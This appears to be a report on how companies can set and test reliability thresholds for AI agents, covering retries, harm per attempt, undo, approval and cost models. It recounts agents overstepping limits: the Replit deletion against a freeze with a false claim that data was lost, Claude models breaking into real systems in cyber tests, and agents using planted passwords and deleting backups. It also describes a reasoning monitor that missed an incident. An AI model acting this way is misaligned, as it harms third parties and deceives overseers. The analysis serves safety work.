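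The reviewer should sample results from first attempts and retries separately. With the example agent, a threshold requiring at least 85% of accepted results to be right would allow two attempts per task (87%) but not three (84%). Even then, only 71% of the results accepted on the second attempt would be right. A person could read all of these, since there would be only about 12 for every 90 tasks. The rule also needs to set a minimum share of tasks completed. Otherwise, a check that rejected nearly everything could satisfy the rule.

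Until the company has measured *f*, it should allow at most one retry, and have a person read anything the check accepts on that retry. On a task the agent can't do, the chance of accepting a wrong result within *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With five attempts, that chance is 41% if *f* is 10%, and 97% if *f* is 50%, which is about the value of *f* for the judges on maths answers. Whenever the company changes the model, it should go back to this cap until it has measured *f* again.

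## Events that matter even if they happen once

Even a perfect check comes too late to prevent harm done during the attempt. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong company on its first attempt and completes the task on its second, the log will record a success after one retry, but the other company will still have the list.

Every retry is another chance for something like this to happen. If each attempt has a chance *q* of causing a harmful event and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one event in *n* attempts is

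1 − (1 − q)^n

This is the formula for pass@k with harm in place of success. If *q* is 0.1%, the chance of at least one harmful event is about 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000.

### Harm per finished task

An agent that succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, and retries until it succeeds, needs 1/*p* attempts per finished task on average. If each attempt has a probability *q* of causing a harmful event, the expected number of harmful events per finished task is *q*/*p*. With *q* at 0.1% and *p* at 50%, that is about 20 harmful events in 10,000 finished tasks. Raising the success rate to 100% would only halve this number, so a company that wants much less harm has to lower *q*.

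The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The example agent keeps retrying its 30 hopeless tasks, and each of those attempts can do harm without finishing anything. With *q* at 0.1%, its 90 tasks give these figures:

| Attempt | Attempts made | Tasks finished | Harmful events per 10,000 tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 20 |
| 2 | 45 | 7.5 | 60 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 3.75 | 100 |
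| 4 | 33.75 | 1.9 | 180 |
| 5 | 31.9 | 0.9 | 340 |

Over all five attempts there are 40 harmful events per 10,000 finished tasks, twice as many as with no retries. A task finished on the fifth attempt carries 17 times as much risk as one finished on the first.

Checkpoints reduce the risk if it depends on how much work the agent does rather than how often it starts. In the earlier six-hour example, checking each third cut the expected work from eight task-lengths to two, which would also cut the expected harm to a quarter.

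*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested how predictable dangerous tasks are, which matters to a company that wants to identify them in advance and keep them from the agent. Nine models attempted 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support systems, for a total of 2,128 runs. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state and looked for changes outside the task. No model caused damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16.

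On the main task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in five of 32 runs, or 16%. At that rate, a tester who ran the task once would miss the problem 84% of the time, and would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

On the main task, the benchmark's own success test scored 19 of 39 damaging runs as successes because it checked only the parts of the database that the task was about. Some of this damage was mild, such as an edited note on a change request. Khurdi also designed the tasks so that damage would be fairly common, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary work. But the study is good evidence that one clean run per task establishes very little.

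### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had forbidden all changes. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it.

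The records survived because the platform had kept a copy, so the deletion was reversible after all, though Lemkin almost didn't find out.

The deletion would have barely changed the agent's success rate. Suppose the agent had completed 400 of 500 requests. Without the deletion, it might have completed 401, for a success rate of 80.2% instead of 80%. If the agent had also produced working code for the request that led to the deletion, a test of the code alone could have counted that request as a success.

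### The Claude incidents

A year later, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. The models were supposed to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's computers. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed:

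- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which Claude used to get further into that company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
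- An internal research model broke into a company's web application, but stopped when it realised that the target was real.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Six runs could change a success rate over 141,006 runs by at most 0.004 percentage points. The rate could also be misleading. The Mythos 5 run ended in a time-out, so it would appear in a log of results alongside runs that had harmlessly got stuck. The research model's run would normally count as a failure too, even though the model was right to stop.

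The overall rate of break-ins, about one run in 23,500, is also a poor guide to what the models do in this situation. Anthropic reported in September that, in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts behaviour on real systems. But if the 30% rate is roughly right for those systems, the chance of at least one such action in five attempts would be 83%.

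Retries would have been especially dangerous here because each would have had the same open connection. All four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the incident.

### A separate limit for severe events

A reliability threshold needs a separate limit on severe events, just as aviation sets one for each severity class. The company should count these events over all attempts, including retries, failures and abandoned runs, and never average them with successes.

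A company can set a limit on severe events per period and convert it to a limit per attempt. Suppose it needs 10,000 finished tasks a year and would tolerate one severe event in ten years. An agent with an even chance of success on every task makes about 20,000 attempts a year, so *q*, the chance of a severe event per attempt, can be at most 1 in 200,000. With up to five attempts per task, the example agent makes about 40,000 attempts a year, so its limit is about 1 in 400,000. Even an agent exactly at its limit has a 63% chance of causing at least one severe event in the ten years, because "one in ten years" is an average.

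If only some attempts could cause the event, those attempts need their own limit, as in the earlier example of payment errors.

The count should also include events that a safeguard stopped, listed separately. If reviewers blocked 19 deletions last year and usually catch 95% of them, one more probably got through.

### Undo

Few companies could run enough tests to support a limit of 1 in 400,000, even if they saw no failures. It is often easier to change the agent's surroundings so that a mistake does no lasting harm. The agent will make as many mistakes as before, but a retry can correct more of them.

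*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exactly restoring what an agent has changed. Someone must have saved the previous state in full, the person responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup can meet the first two conditions, but not the third if, for example, an outsider has already seen a customer list.

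Ordinary backups work well for data that stays inside the company. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran 22 scripted mistakes on four common types of database. They recovered every protected row using the database makers' minimum backup setup, but on two of the four types, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration.

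The researchers also gave live agents tasks that contained hazards, without preparing any backups. Permanent data loss ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before deleting a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agent destroyed only a spare copy stored next to the original data. The agents ran on small open models, and the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have restored the data, so loss rates may be lower in other setups. But the lost copies are a good reason to keep backups where the agent can't reach them.

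In 2026, AI agents deleted the databases of two companies, and Kaya and colleagues point out that both companies were saved by copies the agents couldn't reach. At DataTalks.Club in February, a coding agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally. At PocketOS in April, an agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete both the database and the backups stored with it. The hosting provider had its own backups, and it later changed its system to delay deletions.

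Restoring a file from a backup also erases any edits a colleague has made since the agent changed it. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, merging the versions preserved the later edits when they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work comes to depend on it, so a company should practise restoring data that is several days old.

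### Dry runs and permissions

An agent can also do risky work on a copy first, so that a person or a test can inspect the result before anything real changes. Columbia DAPLab (2026) released software that can branch and restore an agent's whole computing environment, since an agent soon changes much more than a database. Emails and payments will still go out unless the copy intercepts them. Anthropic's tests were also supposed to be simulations, so someone should check that the copy is isolated before the agent starts.

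After the SaaStr deletion, Replit separated development databases from live ones and by default kept the agent out of the live ones. It also improved its restore function. According to Replit's documentation, checkpoints now include the database, and a user can restore them with one click. Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan, but SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a true freeze on changes. Separating the databases is the most valuable of these measures because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions.

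Instructions alone are much weaker. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. If a company writes "never touch the live database" at the start of a long task, the instruction's effect will probably fade in a similar way.

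Removing permissions also has limits. Kaya and colleagues tested setups that let agents edit data but not delete whole tables. On four of the eight types of database tested this way, the restriction hardly reduced the loss of original rows because the agents could still delete rows one by one. Some agents found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, encountered it in 70 trials and used it in 20.

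### Approval of risky actions

Some actions can't be undone or rehearsed, so a person has to approve them beforehand. If 10,000 finished tasks would otherwise include 20 harmful events, a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions would reduce that to about two. The other 18 would become noticed failures.

When a reviewer refuses an action, the task should go to a person instead of being retried automatically, because an imperfect reviewer may eventually approve a harmful action that the agent keeps proposing.

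Asking for approval too often is also risky, because reviewers stop reading carefully. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes by how hard their effects are to undo. About 62% only read information, while 21% were in the class that is hardest to undo. Under their default rule, an agent asks for approval unless an action only reads information or the earlier state can be exactly restored.

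Applied to recorded runs of an older model, a version of this rule would have made the agent ask 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. The agent would also have asked before the harmful action in all 29 runs where one could be identified, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that requires asking before every change. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. A company could probably get most of the benefit by adding that precaution to the simpler rule.

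Sorting the tools also takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI, 75 of the new ratings matched the original list and 67 were stricter. A company that isn't sure whether it can undo an action should assume it can't.

Reviewers should judge the agent's action, not its explanation. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

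### When success is the harm

In some evaluations, each success is evidence of danger, such as when evaluators test whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network. Criminals are often well placed to retry, because they can tell when a break-in has failed and may lose little by trying again.

A low success rate is therefore no comfort. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

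1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

Attempts at the same network may not be independent. If the model can always break into 2% of networks and never into the others, 100 attempts at one network have only a 2% chance of success. But a criminal willing to target any network can attack 100 different ones, and the chance of getting into at least one is again 87%. Failed attacks may alert the defenders, which would lower these figures.

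To keep the chance of any success in 100 independent attempts below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be at most 0.05%. Evaluators can't establish a rate that low with a handful of long, expensive runs. If the true rate were 2%, ten attempts would all fail 82% of the time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice in evaluations, which is to flag a risk if any output shows the dangerous behaviour. It cites 2024 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Under this rule, the result depends heavily on how many outputs the evaluators sample, so a developer should report that number alongside it.

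The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports how many attempts succeed on its "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In results from May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on six of ten attempts at a range called The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on three of ten. Mythos Preview also succeeded on three of ten attempts at a range that no model had completed before, and AISI described that range as completed despite the seven failures.

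NIST, the US standards agency, similarly took one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones as a sign that the Chinese model Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so the result is a poor measure of how often the model would succeed. It is much better evidence that the model can succeed at all, provided that someone has read the record of the successful attempt and ruled out a scoring error.

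Measuring partial progress is useful when successes are rare. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best model with downloadable weights. The best US models averaged 28.5. A model that never finishes but regularly reaches step 28 may need only a small improvement, or some help from a person, to finish.

Such improvements can come quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's count as 12 out of 12. An evaluator relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's score of zero would have had little warning of this improvement. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities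 rather than what a member of the public could get from them.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Jones and colleagues tried to forecast dangerous behaviour before it appears in any test. Because a model may refuse a request today and comply with it tomorrow, they define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. A test with one response per request can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from zero, but repeated sampling can.

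Much of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger batch of requests will usually contain worse ones. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds, they assume that for large *n*

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−g)

The method estimates the constants *c* and *g* from the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then applies the formula to much larger values of *n*.

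Suppose *Q* is 1 in 10,000 for 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 requests. The natural logarithm of 1/*Q* has shrunk by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, *Q* will be about 0.6% for 10,000 requests and 2% for 100,000. The developer can forecast this without having seen any request that works even 1% of the time.

The total risk from *n* different requests, with one response to each, is

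1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where *p₁* to *pₙ* are their elicitation probabilities. This is the earlier formula for accumulated harm, except that the chance can differ each time. Jones and colleagues found that the total can be high even when no single request is likely to work.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, it forecast how likely the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000.

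The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. That is encouraging, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. It also predicted well on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, though a model's answers to these may not match what it does as an agent.

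The method assumes that the test requests are typical of those the model will receive after release. This assumption is weakest for criminal misuse, where the potential harm is greatest, because criminals adapt their requests to what works. The researchers also forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, while a popular model receives billions.

Applying the method to agents would be expensive. At $4 an attempt, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost $400,000. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by no longer sampling requests that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate the elicitation probabilities, but it uses a model's internal activity, which most companies can't access. A company with a small budget would learn more by running the few tasks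 where its agent could do the most damage 20 times each, on a copy of its systems, than by running every task once.

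## Deriving the threshold from costs and human performance

Severe events need their own limit, but a company also has to decide how many ordinary failures to accept. It can work this out from what failures cost, or it can require the agent to be at least as reliable as the people who would otherwise do the work. For the same agent, the two methods can lead to very different thresholds.

### The break-even success rate

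Suppose a person can do a task for *H* dollars. An attempt by the agent costs *a*, and checking its result costs *v*. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the task, the agent saves money when

a + v + (1 − p)H < H

which is the same as *p* > (*a* + *v*)/*H*. With *H* = $200, *a* = $10 and *v* = $30, the break-even success rate is 20%. An agent that fails on three-quarters of its attempts would still save $10 a task.

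Retrying doesn't change this threshold if every attempt has the same chance of success. Each success then costs (*a* + *v*)/*p* on average, which is less than *H* exactly when *p* is above the threshold. Below the threshold, each retry adds to the expected loss.

Most checks miss some failures. Let *u* be the share of failures that nobody notices, and *D* the average cost of one of them. The agent now saves money when

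a + v + (1 − p)(uD + (1 − u)H) < H

or

p > 1 − (H − a − v) / (uD + (1 − u)H)

If the $30 check misses a fifth of failures, the threshold is 71% when an unnoticed failure costs $2,000 and 96% when it costs $20,000. This table gives the threshold for other checks and costs:

| Check | *D* = $500 | *D* = $2,000 | *D* = $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30, misses nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $60, misses 5% of failures | 40% | 55% | 89% |
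| $30, misses 20% of failures | 38% | 71% | 96% |
| None | 62% | 91% | 99% |

A fixed threshold such as 80% is far too strict for some of these cases and far too lenient for others. With the $30 check that misses a fifth of failures, 80% is the break-even rate only if an unnoticed failure costs about $3,200.

METR's researcher said that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, referring to tasks that are both "reliability-critical and poorly verifiable". In the formula, these are tasks with a high *D* and a high *u*. With no checking, the threshold in the example reaches 98% when a failure costs $9,500, which is not an extreme amount for a business. For a task whose failures are cheap and obvious, a 98% threshold would rule out agents that could save a lot of money.

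A better check can lower the threshold more than a cheaper agent can. If attempts were free, the 96% threshold would hardly change. Doubling the spending on checks so that they catch 95% of failures would lower it to 89%. When a failure costs only $500, the more expensive check isn't worth the money.

A company that doesn't know *D* can instead calculate how much an unnoticed failure would have to cost for the agent to only break even. For an agent that succeeds on 85% of attempts, with the $30 check, this is about $4,500. Managers who can't name an exact cost may still be confident that the true figure is well above or below that.

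In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) does a similar calculation with time instead of money, dividing the minutes saved per task by the additional errors per task. In one experiment, consultants without AI answered correctly 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 0.245 more wrong answers, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. The experimenters deliberately chose a task that the model did badly, so the result doesn't apply to consulting work in general.

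The costs need to include everything people do for the agent. METR's researcher lists writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing parts of the work by hand. Some of this takes as long for a small task as for a large one. If a person could do a task for $20, an agent's attempt costs $1 and understanding the result costs $10, the threshold is 55% even if the check catches every failure. Splitting work into shorter tasks can therefore raise the success rate and still lose money.

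### An example from professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula for noticed failures to estimate what OpenAI's models could save. Experienced professionals wrote the benchmark's tasks, which come from 44 occupations. On the 220 publicly released tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. The models cost less than a dollar per task, so the break-even success rate is about 24%.

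Their results fit this:

| Model | Success rate | Cost without AI ÷ cost with one attempt | The same with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o was below the threshold and would have increased the cost, especially with retries. The figures for repeated attempts are based on the assumption that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, which is usually too optimistic. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the figures are too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

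The success rate in these figures is the share of results that experts rated better than a professional's work, which is a demanding standard. Other experts re-rated GPT-5's losing results and considered about 29% bad or catastrophic. If the rest counted as successes, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 82%, and using it would cut the cost of a task by more than half.

The calculation leaves out the cost of serious errors that reviewers miss. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of all its results. If reviewers missed a fifth of those, about one task in 270 would have an unnoticed catastrophic result. GPT-5 saved about $54 a task under the strict standard, so the saving would disappear if each missed catastrophe cost about $15,000. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this cost, the cost of reviewing work done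 by professionals, and the chance that the professionals' work is also unsatisfactory.

These models are old, and the best current ones would probably do much better. But review time limits the gain however good the model is. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times faster than a professional. Lijo calculates that if a person spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, GPT-5 can't make the work more than about 3.6 times faster, even if every result is right.

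### Assisting a person or acting alone

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. They suggest that coding assistants became widely used despite their errors because a person approves their work before it takes effect. When a customer-service agent works alone, its answer is final. In the first example, removing the $30 check raises the threshold from 71% to 91% if an unnoticed failure costs $2,000.

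Many companies review only some of an agent's work. In *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If reviewers checked a random 15% of runs in the $2,000 example, the threshold would be about 90%, hardly lower than with no review. If they could pick 15% of runs that contained 70% of the failures, the threshold would fall to 81%. Partial review is therefore useful mainly when someone can tell which runs are risky.

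McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of a customer-service agent in banking, and tokens 20–25%. Halving the oversight would save about 36% of that cost, compared with about 11% from halving the price of tokens. In an illustrative example, the full cost of opening an account falls from $50–150 to $10–30, even though the work involves five to seven agents and two to four teams of people. These are a consultancy's estimates, so a company should use its own records to set a threshold.

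The effort a check takes also depends on who does it. In a Norwegian newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day, a person checks every one. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, argues that checking is easy for whoever did the work. A reporter already knows what was said in an interview, while another reviewer would have to find out. When an agent does a whole task alone, no person has that knowledge when the result arrives, so checking it takes more effort.

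Automatic review costs far less than a person's time. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), other models criticised an agent's work on command-line tasks so that the agent could revise it. With one critic, agents succeeded on 62.7% of tasks at a total cost of 47 cents per task. With four critics, they succeeded on 65.8% for 62 cents, or about $5 per additional success. Four successive rounds of criticism gave almost the same success rate (66.1%) but cost 77 cents, mostly because the agent did more work between rounds. These figures are averages, and the effect of further rounds varied by model. A second round raised the success rate of Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2%, but lowered that of Kimi K2.7 Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

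People are poor at judging how much time an agent saves them. In METR's early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, and Lijo notes that they misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. Tools have improved greatly since then, but a company should still measure the time people spend on complete tasks, including later repairs, instead of asking them to estimate the time saved.

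### Reviewers respond to the agent

The formula treats *u* as fixed, but reviewers can choose how long to check. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Reviewers who know the agent's error rate and want to minimise the total time should spend about 18 minutes per result if 30% of results are wrong, and about six minutes if 3% are.

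In both cases, about 0.85% of results still contain an error after the check. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it errs on fewer than 0.85% of results and checking is no longer worthwhile. The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumptions, such as at most one important error per result. But in this example reviewers miss 3% of the worse agent's errors and 28% of the better one's, which is another reason to measure *u* again whenever the agent changes.

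Reviewers who trust the agent too much are faster, but they let more errors through. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Of the drafts, 30% contained errors. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. The experiment covers one model with explicit instructions about costs, so it is only weak evidence about human reviewers.

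People may also get worse at checking over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of AI weakens the skills overseers need. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't give a rate of decline to put into the formula. If reviewers in the $2,000 example went from missing 20% of failures to missing 40%, the threshold would rise from 71% to 83%, and an agent with a 75% success rate would go from saving $20 a task to losing $70. The company can watch for such a decline by occasionally planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch.

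### As reliable as the people who would do the work

Requiring an agent to match people avoids having to put a price on failures. But a company has to choose what to compare. So far the formula has assumed that people never fail. Suppose instead that they make an unnoticed error on 2% of tasks, each costing $20,000. The real cost of having a person do the task is then $600 instead of $200. With the $30 check that misses a fifth of the agent's failures, three reasonable rules give three thresholds:

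| Rule | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| Succeed as often as people do | 98% |
| Let no more errors reach customers than people do | 91% |
| Cost no more than people do, including errors | 88% |

The 98% rule leaves out the check, so it is stricter than necessary for an agent that assists a person. The 91% rule compares complete workflows and is usually the fairest for customers. If an unnoticed error cost only $2,000, the cost threshold would drop to 66%, but the 91% rule would stay the same because the human comparison does not account for money saved.

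As with self-driving cars, the threshold also depends on which people the agent has to match. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on real work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, and graded them by the standards it expects of its staff. The two leading models met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An organisation that would have hired a contractor could therefore accept a model that fails the employee standard. Employees may also not always meet the standard their employer expects.

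One proposal is to find the task length at which human and AI success curves cross, and to treat the agent as better than people at shorter tasks. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded, so the same kind of logistic curve can be fitted to both. The testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes and GPT-5's was 137 minutes. But GPT-5's success rate fell faster with task length, so the testers did better on tasks longer than about four and a half hours.

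At that length, both succeeded on about 36% of attempts. A company that delegated every task up to the crossing point would therefore see the longest of them fail almost two times out of three. That might be reasonable for research problems that people also rarely solve, but it shows that an agent can match human performance and still be unreliable.

The crossing point also depends heavily on how well the human testers performed. Claude Opus 4.5's curve had almost the same slope as theirs, so the two lines barely converged, and the calculated crossing was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. METR's curve has people succeeding on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50%, the crossing falls to 36 minutes. The 444-billion-minute figure is therefore useless as a threshold, although it suggests that the model did at least as well as METR's testers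 on the tasks they attempted. Newer agents have much longer horizons, so comparing them with the same testers would be even less useful for setting a limit.

### Objections to both methods

A company may ignore costs that fall on others. If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, again with the $30 check, a manager who counts only the company's labour sees a cost of $56 a task instead of $200. But 2% of tasks end in an unnoticed failure that costs other people $20,000, which adds an average of $400 a task. Using the agent therefore saves the company $144 a task but raises the total cost to everyone by $256.

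The same thing can happen inside a company. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who chooses whether to use AI and how carefully to check its output. The employee has to do the checking but bears only part of the loss from an error, so it can be rational to delegate with little or no checking even when this harms the employer. In the model, a slight difference in checking skill can determine whether an employee reviews the output carefully or not at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a similar pressure on whole companies, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of having people verify it.

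One solution is to include everyone's losses in *D*, and liability makes companies do some of this. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal confirmed that companies are liable for what their AI chatbots tell people. But many customers never discover an error or don't find it worth suing over, so a company that counts only its expected legal bills will set the threshold too low. The human comparison protects outsiders better because it limits the error rate however much the company saves. It doesn't protect them fully, because if cheap agents lead a company to do ten times as many tasks, the same error rate produces ten times as many errors.

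Another objection is that few companies know how often their own people fail. Records usually contain only reported errors, and staff may quietly correct the rest. The company can assume that people never make unnoticed errors, which gives the strictest cost threshold. In the $20,000 example, that threshold is 96%, compared with 92% if people make such errors on 1% of tasks and 88% if they make them on 2%. If the agent's reliability falls between these figures, it is worth measuring how often people make unnoticed errors.

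To compare the agent with people, the company can give both the same tasks and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who produced them. It should pay people for quality. *CoworkerBench* paid participants $100 per simulated workday and up to $50 more for meeting its criteria, with no reward for speed. The researchers dropped seven workdays on two tasks that nobody finished, because the software could not make bulk edits to a spreadsheet quickly enough. This was fair if the software was at fault, but leaving out failures makes human performance look better.

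Both methods also compare averages, which don't reflect that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose agents do 10,000 tasks a day and fail at 1% of them. If the failures are independent, between 70 and 130 tasks will fail on almost every day. If instead a shared fault makes every copy fail on one day in a hundred, all 10,000 tasks will fail on that day and none will fail on the others. The average is 100 failures a day in both cases, but a company with enough staff to redo 500 tasks a day can handle only the independent failures.

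People share errors too, as when everyone follows the same mistaken manual, but they rarely all make them at the same time. However, a single correction can fix a shared fault in every copy. The company can also limit the damage by trying each new version on 5% of tasks first, so that at most 500 fail on the first day. If it can't do this, it should calculate *D* for the whole batch of failures, including the cost of being overwhelmed, and set a stricter threshold than the average alone would require.

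## Testing whether the agent meets the threshold

A company may require, for example, that its agent succeed on 99% of tasks of one kind. The simplest test is to draw tasks of that kind at random, give the agent one attempt at each, and accept the agent only if it never fails.

### How many successes in a row

An agent with a success rate of *R* gets through *n* independent attempts without a failure with probability R^n. For a confidence level *C*, an agent that only just misses the threshold should pass no more often than 1 − C, so the test needs R^n ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of attempts:

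n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99% success at 95% confidence, this is ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The table also shows how often agents that are better than required would pass:

| Required success rate | Successes in a row | Agent with half the permitted failures passes | Agent with a tenth of them passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 23% | 75% |
| 90% | 29 | 23% | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 22% | 74% |
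| 99% | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |

If an agent completes *n* attempts without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Each additional nine of reliability therefore makes the test ten times as long.

A test at a lower confidence level needs fewer runs. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study of self-driving cars from the research organisation RAND, notes that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components. At that level, 69 successes in a row would be enough for a 99% threshold, but an agent with a 98% success rate would pass a quarter of the time.

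### Good agents that fail the test

An agent that is 99.5% reliable fails half as often as a 99% threshold permits, but it has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-attempt test. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent must fail no more than about one task in 2,800.

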